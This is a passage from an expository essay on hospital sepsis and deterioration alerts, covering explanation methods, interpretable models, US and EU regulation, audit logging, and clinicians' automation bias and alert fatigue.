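When an input is wrong, the software has to recalculate the score with the right value to show how the correction changes the risk. Subtracting the input's points can give the wrong answer. For example, a nurse who discovers that the lactate was mistyped may subtract its 15 points and conclude that the risk is 15%, but the model's prediction from heart rate alone is 10%. Lactate adds 10 points by itself and heart rate adds 5. Having both adds another 10, which the method splits evenly between them. Removing lactate removes all 10 of those shared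 points, including the 5 credited to heart rate.

The 15 points also do not mean that lactate causes that much risk. A high lactate is largely a sign of other problems, so a drug that lowered it without treating the infection might not help the patient. The points do not show that the prediction is correct either, because the method would still assign 15 points to lactate and 10 to heart rate if the patient's real risk were 3%.

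It is also unclear what "lactate alone" means, because a model normally needs a value for every input. Software often fills in the missing inputs with values from other patients, and the choice of those patients affects the explanation. A lactate level that stands out on an ordinary ward may be unremarkable in intensive care. The number of input combinations also doubles with each added input, from four for two inputs to 2⁶⁶, or about 74 quintillion, for the 66 inputs of Epic's revised model. Programs therefore use shortcuts, some exact for decision trees and others approximate.

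For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output. One way to make a heat map is to cover each small patch and record how far the prediction falls. Heat maps can expose gross errors. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a neural network could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and their heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place on the image. Pneumonia was much more common at one of the hospitals, so a pneumonia detector could do well just by recognizing the hospital. But when a heat map highlights a plausible part of the lung, the doctor still does not know what the software found there.

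Software that applies a guideline can show which of the guideline's criteria the patient meets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes such a program in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The program lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure, identifies the guideline, shows how the patient's details match its criteria, and reports any expected information missing from the record. A doctor can check each step but still has to decide whether the guideline suits this patient.

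A language model can explain its output in sentences and draw on doctors' notes that a points table leaves out. It writes these explanations as it writes any other text, by generating likely words. They may therefore be unfaithful, meaning that they do not describe what drove the output, and they may include made-up facts.

### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop relying on explanations calculated afterwards when decisions have serious consequences. She says such an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person who relies on it doesn't know which.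 The Shapley example has this weakness, since nobody could work out from the shares of 15 and 10 that the model predicts 10% without the lactate.

Rudin instead proposes using models whose actual calculations people can follow. One of her examples is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are monitoring. A computer chose the items and their points from past cases, but the score is short enough to memorize. One point corresponds to a risk of about 12%, two points to 27% and three to 50%. A machine-learned score can therefore be as easy to check as NEWS2.

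Rudin disputes the common objection that simple models are less accurate than complex ones. She argues that the difference is often small or absent when the data are a table of meaningful measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. She adds that developers find mistakes more easily in a model they can follow, and that correcting those mistakes can make it more accurate than the complex one.

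Defenders of complex models answer that a small difference can still matter. Michigan had 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis in a little under a year, so a model with a sensitivity two percentage points higher would have flagged about 51 more of them. They also point to images and free text, which don't provide a short list of measurements for a points table. Rudin accepts that interpretable models are harder to build for such data, but she thinks it can be done. Even a simple type of formula is hard to follow if it has hundreds of inputs.

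The decision trees in Epic's revised model outperformed the original logistic regression, but Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis used in training, so the result does not settle the dispute. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same patients, using the same definition. A hospital or vendor can do this for any alert, and if the complex model catches hardly any more cases, there is little reason to prefer it.

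The original Epic model also shows a limit of Rudin's proposal. An interpretable model makes faults easier to find, but somebody still has to look for them. If administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula, as Epic said, any of them could have noticed that its inputs included antibiotic orders. Hundreds of hospitals still ran the model.

### Independent review in US law

In the United States, a vendor's legal obligations depend partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its software's recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. This matters to vendors because they often need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell a device. To escape, software must meet all four of these conditions:

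- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as diagnoses, individual test results or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations that support a health professional's decision.
- It is intended to let her independently review the basis of those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

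The FDA's current interpretation of these conditions is its guidance of January 29, 2026, which superseded a version of January 6. The guidance is not binding, and vendors can satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that vendors provide:

- the purpose of the software and the users and patients it is meant for;
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them, and how good the data must be;
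- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including their general method, their data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any input values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Only the last item concerns a particular alert. The others describe the software as a whole and include evidence from validation. The FDA expects clinicians to need both kinds of information. It wants vendors to put the most useful details first to avoid overloading clinicians, and it makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. But vendors have some freedom in how they describe the algorithm. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA asked for the algorithm's logic or methods in its previous guidance, from 2022, but may now accept a description of the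 general approach.

One of the FDA's examples shows why good overall results are not enough. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It reports summary performance against later cancer detection, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. It still fails the FDA's test because the vendor does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and provides no information about the key variables behind each recommendation.

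Two companies with similar products can therefore end up under different rules. Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026) describes some vendors who disclose their data, sources and logic and treat their software as exempt, and others who keep this information secret and fall under device regulation. This gives vendors a reason to be open, but someone who holds the Validation View could object that it is the wrong incentive, because a vendor can avoid FDA review by showing its reasoning without first proving to the agency that the software works. The recommended summary of clinical studies only partly answers this objection, because buyers of exempt software have to judge the studies themselves.

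The FDA has also changed how it treats software that gives only one recommendation. The 2022 guidance required a list of options, so software that named a single drug or diagnosis counted as a device. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that this made little sense when only one option was clinically appropriate. The FDA still interprets the law the same way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements in such cases if the software meets all the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Covington adds that the FDA does not define when a single option is "clinically appropriate", so vendors have to guess how far the exception extends.

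### Why urgent alerts fail the test

The FDA considers that software for a critical and time-sensitive decision fails the independent-review condition, however good its explanation, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias.

The FDA illustrates the point with two versions of a program that predicts cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. Both use the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for the version that predicts the risk of future events for a doctor to consider, but the version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight. The two versions could give nearly the same explanation and differ only in how much time the doctor has to consider it.

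The same leniency applies to an estimate of a lung transplant patient's risk of death within 90 days or a year, which can help doctors and patients plan the operation. It does not apply to a prediction that such a patient will die in hospital if the prediction uses nearly live measurements and is meant to trigger an immediate response.

The 2022 guidance also treated urgent software as a device, but it based this on the condition about supporting a professional's decision. On January 6 the FDA moved most of this reasoning to the condition about independent review, and on January 29 it removed wording left over from the earlier discussion. Covington notes that the overall approach to urgent software is unchanged and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The move makes the reasoning clearer, because the FDA's main concern is whether anyone has time to use an explanation.

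The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and then alerts a clinician. Another example is a deterioration alert that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the health record. That alert would be a device even if staff had time to review it, because the FDA treats the series of readings as a pattern. Many drug alerts can be exempt if the prescriber can review their basis. Examples include warnings that two drugs interact or that a patient about to receive the heart drug digoxin has low potassium.

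The FDA's position therefore supports explaining alerts when clinicians have time to think, but gives little support for relying on explanations in an emergency. The agency may be too pessimistic about very short explanations. A nurse can notice an impossible lactate value in a few seconds, though she can't assess the data behind a 66-input model that quickly.

### Alerts already in use

Many hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years without FDA clearance. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that it had received the first clearance for software that continuously monitors patients for sepsis. Its press release, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes), also states that such tools have "historically sat outside FDA oversight". The company has an obvious interest in publicizing this, but if the claim is right, hospitals'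 earlier alerts lacked clearance, including both Epic models. The FDA intends to focus its oversight on software like its sepsis example, but guidance alone does not force a hospital to stop using an alert.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

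Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still treated the January guidance as current in November. In July the FDA asked for comments on the safety of exempt software, including alert fatigue and overreliance, for a report the law requires every two years. In August it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy.

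The more important change comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool such as a sepsis alert has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, including its intended patients, training data and validation results. A rule published in October 2026 ends this requirement on December 28, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports. The rule also removes the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools.

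One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions while caring for patients, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This suggests that clinicians may not read an explanation that takes an extra click to open, but it is weak evidence against putting a one-line reason in the alert. Some commenters on the rule objected that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software.

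Clinicians may need the same facts indirectly. Blackman and Veerapen's defence of opaque models assumed that doctors could compare their patients with the people whose data trained the model. Once the rule takes effect, a hospital that uses an uncleared sepsis alert may have to require information about those people in its contract with the vendor.

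## The case for recording every recommendation

An explanation helps one clinician with one patient. If a hospital laboratory switches its lactate results from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre without telling the team that runs the sepsis alert, a normal result of 1.8 will arrive as about 16. A nurse who sees lactate listed as the main reason for an alert may realise that the value makes no sense for a patient who is sitting up and eating, and dismiss the alert. Twenty other nurses may do the same that night, each thinking she has found a typing error.

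If the hospital records every recommendation and the inputs behind it, an analyst can see that lactate values jumped at 2 p.m. on Tuesday. She can list every patient the software scored after that, find the ones who received antibiotics they didn't need, and get the data feed repaired. Without such a record, a hospital can't reliably reconstruct, count and correct errors like this.

### What tests before use cannot foresee

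No earlier test could have caught the change of units, because it hadn't happened yet, and the same is true of larger changes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally. The researchers found fairly minor drift between 2016 and 2019. They separately analysed the change from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic began, as sudden drift. They recommend regular performance audits of such models, with agreed limits on acceptable drift.

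Other errors are too rare for a test to catch. If an error affects a share p of patients, the probability that a test on n patients contains no case of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects one patient in 10,000, a silent trial of 5,000 patients has about a 61% chance of including no cases. A health system with 200,000 encounters a year would have about 20 cases, spread across different wards and months. Someone needs to be able to compare those cases, which requires a record of each recommendation.

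Drug regulators face the same problem, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after approving a drug. Supporters of the Validation View rely on the comparison with drugs, but it also supports monitoring. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* credits Embi with proposing the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for the equivalent work on healthcare algorithms, and argues that AI devices need monitoring and, if necessary, recall. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, treat continual monitoring and updating as a form of quality improvement, which hospitals already use for problems such as infections and falls.

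Correcting a model can cause new errors. *Emerging algorithmic bias* warns that updates designed for the whole population can unexpectedly affect fairness between groups, and that a single assessment during development can't assure fairness later. A hospital therefore has to check fairness between groups after each update.

Monitoring also requires deciding what to do about a bad result. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing a plan before deployment that states the baseline performance, the people responsible, and the conditions for returning to an older version or retiring the tool. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children* describes a more specific plan from Oman, in which a committee will review performance by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment every six months during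 a pilot. If the committee finds a meaningful disparity, the researchers will pause output for the affected group while they recalibrate the tool.

### One complete entry

In the entry below, a doctor overrode a sepsis alert for an invented patient. For each field, the last column gives a question that a reviewer could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 02:40 | How long before the onset of sepsis did the alert fire? |
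| Model version | 2.3, in use since 1 March | Did this kind of error begin with an update? |
| Inputs as they stood | Pulse 112; breaths 24; temperature 37.7 °C; systolic pressure 104; white cells 14.1; lactate 4.6; oxygen not charted, so software assumed room air | Was the fault in the model or in its data? |
| Score | 41 | Would a higher threshold have prevented the alert? |
| Threshold | 35 | Did the software follow the hospital's settings? |
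| Text shown | "High risk of sepsis. Consider blood culture and antibiotics." | Was the advice itself safe? |
| Explanation shown | "Main reasons: lactate, pulse, breathing rate" | Could the doctor see which measurements mattered? |
| Who saw it | Nurse A at 02:44; Dr B at 02:58 | Did the doctor reject the alert or never receive it? |
| Action | Dr B dismissed it at 02:59 and ordered a repeat lactate | Did the alert change the patient's care? |
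| Override reason | "Seizure at 02:05 explains lactate" | Did the doctor have a reason, or just click past? |
| Later outcome | Met Sepsis-3 criteria at 11:20; antibiotics at 11:40; intensive care; discharged 27 March | Was the alert right? |

The patient developed sepsis less than nine hours after the alert, so the alert was right, but the doctor's reason for overriding it was also sensible. Without a record of that reason, a reviewer would see only that the doctor ignored a correct warning.

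A hospital can't rely on the patient's chart to show what inputs the model had, because the chart may change afterwards. In this case the nurse started oxygen at 02:10, after the seizure, but charted it at 03:30 with the earlier time. Anyone who reads the chart the next day will see a patient on oxygen at 02:40 and may assume the model took it into account.

Supporters of validation could suggest that a hospital repeat its validation every year using ordinary health records instead of recording every recommendation. This could show how well the model works on complete data, but not how well it worked that night, because the repeated test would include the oxygen data and might produce a different score from the one Dr B saw.

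Someone has to add the outcome later and state which definition of sepsis it uses. Until outcomes arrive, *TRIAGE* recommends watching indirect signs, such as shifts in the inputs or in the distribution of predicted risks. This would reveal the jump in lactate values within hours.

Finding missed cases also requires recording the scores that triggered no alert. At the original Epic model's rate of 72 scores per patient per day, a hospital with 1,000 inpatients would accumulate about 26 million scores a year. At two kilobytes each, they would take up about 53 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The larger expense is the staff time needed to review cases. Spending ten minutes on each of the 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert in the Michigan test would take about 1,160 hours, not counting time spent on missed cases.

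Alerts from language models need even more detailed records. An analyst who has the inputs and the exact version of a risk score can usually recalculate it. A language model's output is often partly random, so the same notes may produce different advice the next time, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The hospital therefore has to store the text the clinician saw, along with the notes and instructions given to the model.

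### Access logs, model logs and audits

An access log records who opened or changed a patient's record, and when. Hospitals use it mainly to protect privacy, for example to catch an employee who looks up a neighbour. For the invented patient, it would show that Nurse A and Dr B opened the chart, but not that the score was 41 or that the software had assumed room air.

A model log records the software's version, inputs, score and output. An audit log in the full sense, like the entry above, also records what the clinician did and what happened to the patient. Vendors and regulators often use "audit" for access logs too, so a hospital that reads "full audit trail" in a sales brochure should ask which kind of log it will get.

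In an audit, a person examines these records to answer a question. For example, a quality nurse might pull every alert that doctors dismissed in March for patients who developed sepsis within a day. If she found late oxygen entries in a third of them, the hospital could change how staff chart oxygen or have the software prompt staff for the missing value. A log can lead to such changes only if someone examines it, but whether hospitals do so is a separate question from whether they should keep logs.

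### European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require logs for many clinical alerts, but this requirement has not yet taken effect. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, or a safety component of one. The duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm CMS gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

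The Act lists stand-alone high-risk systems by use, and these must comply by 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes automatic logging among the delayed duties. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the 2027 deadline may apply to some hospital software.

The original text of the Act sets out these duties:

| Duty | Company that supplies the system | Hospital that uses it |
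|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and monitoring | No separate duty to build logging |
| Log retention | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Monitor the system in use and tell the supplier about risks |
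| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, generally within 15 days and within 10 after a death | Inform the supplier immediately, then the authorities |

For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already covers injuries and deaths. That regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Until August 2028, a manufacturer may therefore have to report a patient's death after a faulty alert even though the AI Act did not require it to keep the log that would help explain the death.

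The logging duty also requires less than the entry above. The Act does not list the fields that a medical system must record, so a supplier could probably comply without recording the override reason or the patient's outcome. Six months is long enough to learn whether a patient had sepsis, but a hospital that deletes its logs at that point can't compare this winter's alerts with last winter's.

### US certification rules

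In the United States, the closest rule to a logging requirement for alerts is ONC's certification rule for health record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) describes a feedback function that lets users respond to an alert and the hospital export their responses. The exported record must contain at least the alert, the action taken, any user comment, the user's identity, the date and the location.

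This requirement covers only what ONC calls evidence-based interventions. According to Alabama HIMSS, a chapter of a health-technology association, these exclude anything ONC defines as a predictive intervention, which broadly means a model that learned from training data. So a hand-written alert based on Medicare's sepsis criteria needs the feedback function, but neither version of the Epic model does. This seems backwards, because a reviewer needs a record much more for a model with 66 inputs than for a hand-written rule.

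The rule requires little detail even for the alerts it covers. For the invented patient, the record would show that Dr B dismissed a sepsis alert on a certain ward on 14 March and gave a seizure as the reason. It need not include the model version, inputs, score, threshold or outcome. The rule also requires vendors to offer the function without requiring doctors to use it.

HTI-5, ONC's deregulatory rule of October 2026, keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based alerts, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. But it weakens federal oversight of monitoring. Vendors will no longer have to make certain information about predictive tools available, including how and how often someone checks a tool's validity over time. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds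 that certification will no longer cover whether developers monitor their models for drift. Developers will also stop submitting plans for testing their certified products in real-world use.

The HTI-5 proposal (Federal Register, 2025) went further and would have removed the certification requirements for access logs, including their protection against tampering. Legal 500 reports that the final rule kept all the privacy and security requirements. Hospitals also have a separate duty under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. US law therefore does more to preserve a record of who opened a chart than of what a predictive model recommended. Alerts that the FDA regulates as devices carry a duty to report deaths and serious injuries, but that duty does not require logging every recommendation.

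ONC has begun work on its next rule, HTI-6, and could propose it before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Hospital accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, recommends more than the certification rule requires. It issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* lists local validation before deployment and continuous monitoring afterwards among the guidance's principles. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues write in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance also covers reporting of safety events, and they stress that it is not binding.

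Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that in 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification in the responsible use of AI, and CHAI published playbooks to help hospitals prepare for it. The playbooks cover oversight committees, risk assessments, managing tools from purchase to retirement, and supervising outside vendors. Applicants must show that they have monitoring processes, but applying is voluntary. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the program assesses a hospital's governance and does not certify individual AI products, so a certificate is not evidence that the hospital's sepsis alert is accurate.

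## The case against relying on clinician review

An audit log helps a hospital correct an error after it has happened. Until then, the last check on a wrong alert is the nurse or doctor who receives it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop".

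Some doctors and legal scholars think hospitals and regulators rely far too much on clinician review. The law professor Nicholson Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that much of the work of governing medical AI falls to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call this oversight symbolic because clinicians under time pressure often give only cursory approval.

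### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead clinicians to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alert came (an error of omission). For example, after a year with a reliable deterioration alert, a nurse may call the response team when the alert fires for a patient who is fine, and may wait when a patient looks grey but no alert has fired.

Clinicians' habit of deferring to a model is often reasonable. Khera, Simon and Ross (2023), in *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, accept that it may benefit patients where the model performs well. It does harm where the model performs badly, and a clinician may not know which setting she is in. They were commenting on an experiment in which biased advice made hospital clinicians less accurate. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they expected the usual time pressures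 of clinical work to make such errors worse.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but its wrong estimates also led them to abandon correct answers, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

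Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is not good evidence that she checked the advice. The sample was small, and estimating cell percentages is unlike answering an alert on a busy ward, so the 7% may not apply there.

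Fear of blame can add to automation bias. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) cites research in which people held physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators when care involving AI went badly. An unsure doctor therefore has a reason to follow the software even when her own judgement is slightly better.

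### Dismissing right advice

Alert fatigue also leads clinicians to miss true alerts. When most alerts are false, clinicians get into the habit of clicking past all of them. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81% of physicians said the number of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55% admitted dismissing some without reading them.

The best measurements come from medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers who later compared the overrides with charts and guidelines judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate.

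These ranges don't show the large differences between types of alert. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column below is the study's override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
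|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracks only its override rate can't tell good overrides from bad ones.

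Judgements of whether an override is appropriate also vary. One intensive-care study in the review found that none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate, and another found that 84% were. The difference may come from the alerts or from the reviewers' criteria.

There is less evidence of this kind for deterioration alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from vital-sign monitors. Thirty of the studies reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and in some of these, staff had disabled or avoided the alarms.

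### Why fixing one failure can worsen the other

In the Michigan test of the original Epic model, about 12 of every 100 alerts were right. A nurse who dismissed all 100 without looking would be correct about 88 times, but she would ignore 12 patients with sepsis. If the hospital improved the alert until 90 of every 100 were right and a nurse followed them all without looking, 10 patients would get treatment they did not need. False alarms would also be so rare that she might stop expecting them.

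If the hospital achieves this accuracy by raising the threshold, the alert will miss more patients, and staff who have learned to trust it are more likely to be reassured when it doesn't fire. If the hospital lowers the threshold to catch those patients, the false alarms return. In the interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, quality and safety leaders worried most that an alert would fail to fire, which suggests that managers prefer false alarms to missed patients. Clinicians responded to the many false alarms by overriding most alerts.

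Rules for clinicians involve the same tradeoff. Requiring a written reason for every override may stop clinicians from dismissing a correct alert, but it also makes a wrong alert easier to follow than to override. Warning them that the software is often wrong will probably make them dismiss more alerts, both correct and wrong. Both errors decrease only if clinicians get better at telling correct alerts from wrong ones, which usually takes time with the patient or the chart.

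### How long a real review takes

The time needed for review each shift is the number of alerts multiplied by the minutes spent on each. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports, so it can't establish that the alerts were the cause, but it gives a realistic range for the number of alerts per shift.

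*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) provides a lower bound on how long a review takes. Clinicians in the experiment spent about 20 minutes on nine written cases, or a little over two minutes each. The researchers had already condensed each patient's record, whereas a nurse on a ward has to open the chart, find the relevant results and look at the patient, which could easily take ten minutes.

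| Alerts in a 12-hour shift | At 2 minutes each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes (3% of the shift) | 100 minutes (14%) |
| 20 | 40 minutes (6%) | 200 minutes (28%) |
| 40 | 80 minutes (11%) | 400 minutes (56%) |

If the nurse spent ten minutes on each of 20 alerts and 12% of them were right, she would spend almost three hours of her shift on false alarms.

Reviewing every alert across a whole institution is even less manageable. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* counted 3.7 million alerts that interrupted staff at one institution between January and June 2023. Spending two minutes on each would take about 124,000 hours, or roughly 120 people working full-time over those six months.

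Some clinics have nobody qualified to do the review. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price points out that AI could bring eye care to places without an ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every result.

### Fewer alerts, and a team to screen them

The least controversial remedy is to remove bad alerts. At the institution with 3.7 million interruptions, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides, so correcting a handful could greatly reduce overrides. The hospital in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 messages a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts had little effect on prescribing, though the study did not measure harm to patients.

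Many of the alerts that remain after a large cut may be useless. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, to about 12. Even if the redesign kept every significant alert, about two-thirds of those 12 would be insignificant.

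Another option is to send alerts to a dedicated team, which contacts the ward only when a patient needs attention. The Michigan figures suggest that this is feasible for a single sepsis alert. The 6,971 hospitalizations with an alert come to about 21 a day, which is three and a half hours of work if each takes ten minutes. One nurse on duty at a time could do this alongside other tasks. About every second day, the nurse would find a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

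The team would have time to review alerts and could learn the software's usual faults. But its members would work mainly from the chart, and passing a message to the ward takes time that a patient with sepsis may not have. They would also see mostly false alarms, so they could develop alert fatigue themselves.

*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for a looser arrangement in which the software acts first, staff check afterwards, and uncertain cases go to a person. This might suit a cheap, safe action such as ordering a lactate test, but it would be much riskier for starting antibiotics.

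### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

Clinicians may be less easily swayed by an AI's advice if they write down their own assessment first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians to make an independent first assessment and running drills in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. In a newsletter on healthcare innovation, Patel proposes that the software hide its advice until clinicians have documented their own thinking.

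The pathology experiment gives some reason for doubt. The experts made their own estimates first, yet the AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own did. This is weak evidence, because the experts may have forgotten their initial estimates after two weeks.

Having clinicians record their judgement before they see the software's output is also awkward for alerts, which arrive unrequested. A doctor about to prescribe a drug can record her reasons before the software displays its advice. But a nurse who is interrupted by a prompt to estimate how likely a certain patient is to have sepsis can tell that something triggered an alert. Recording each judgement also makes the review longer.

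### Withholding advice when the model is uncertain

Under selective prediction, the software hides advice that is likely to be wrong and shows the clinician an instruction to decide alone. Most earlier evaluations simulated this, on the assumption that clinicians would then decide exactly as they would without any software. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

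The study used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them, or none. Each condition had a standard treatment, so each patient required three separate decisions. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100.

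Every clinician first treated three patients without AI. Then 125 clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions for six more patients. The other 134 saw the same kind of display, but with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold. Before continuing, these 134 had to confirm they understood that the message did not mean the patient lacked the condition.

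The researchers chose what to withhold by comparing the predictions with diagnoses that at least four physicians had made from the full records. They picked 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on these 28 only about 10% of the time. Three of each clinician's six AI-assisted patients had at least one of these predictions. The results below cover only decisions about those 28.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
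|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

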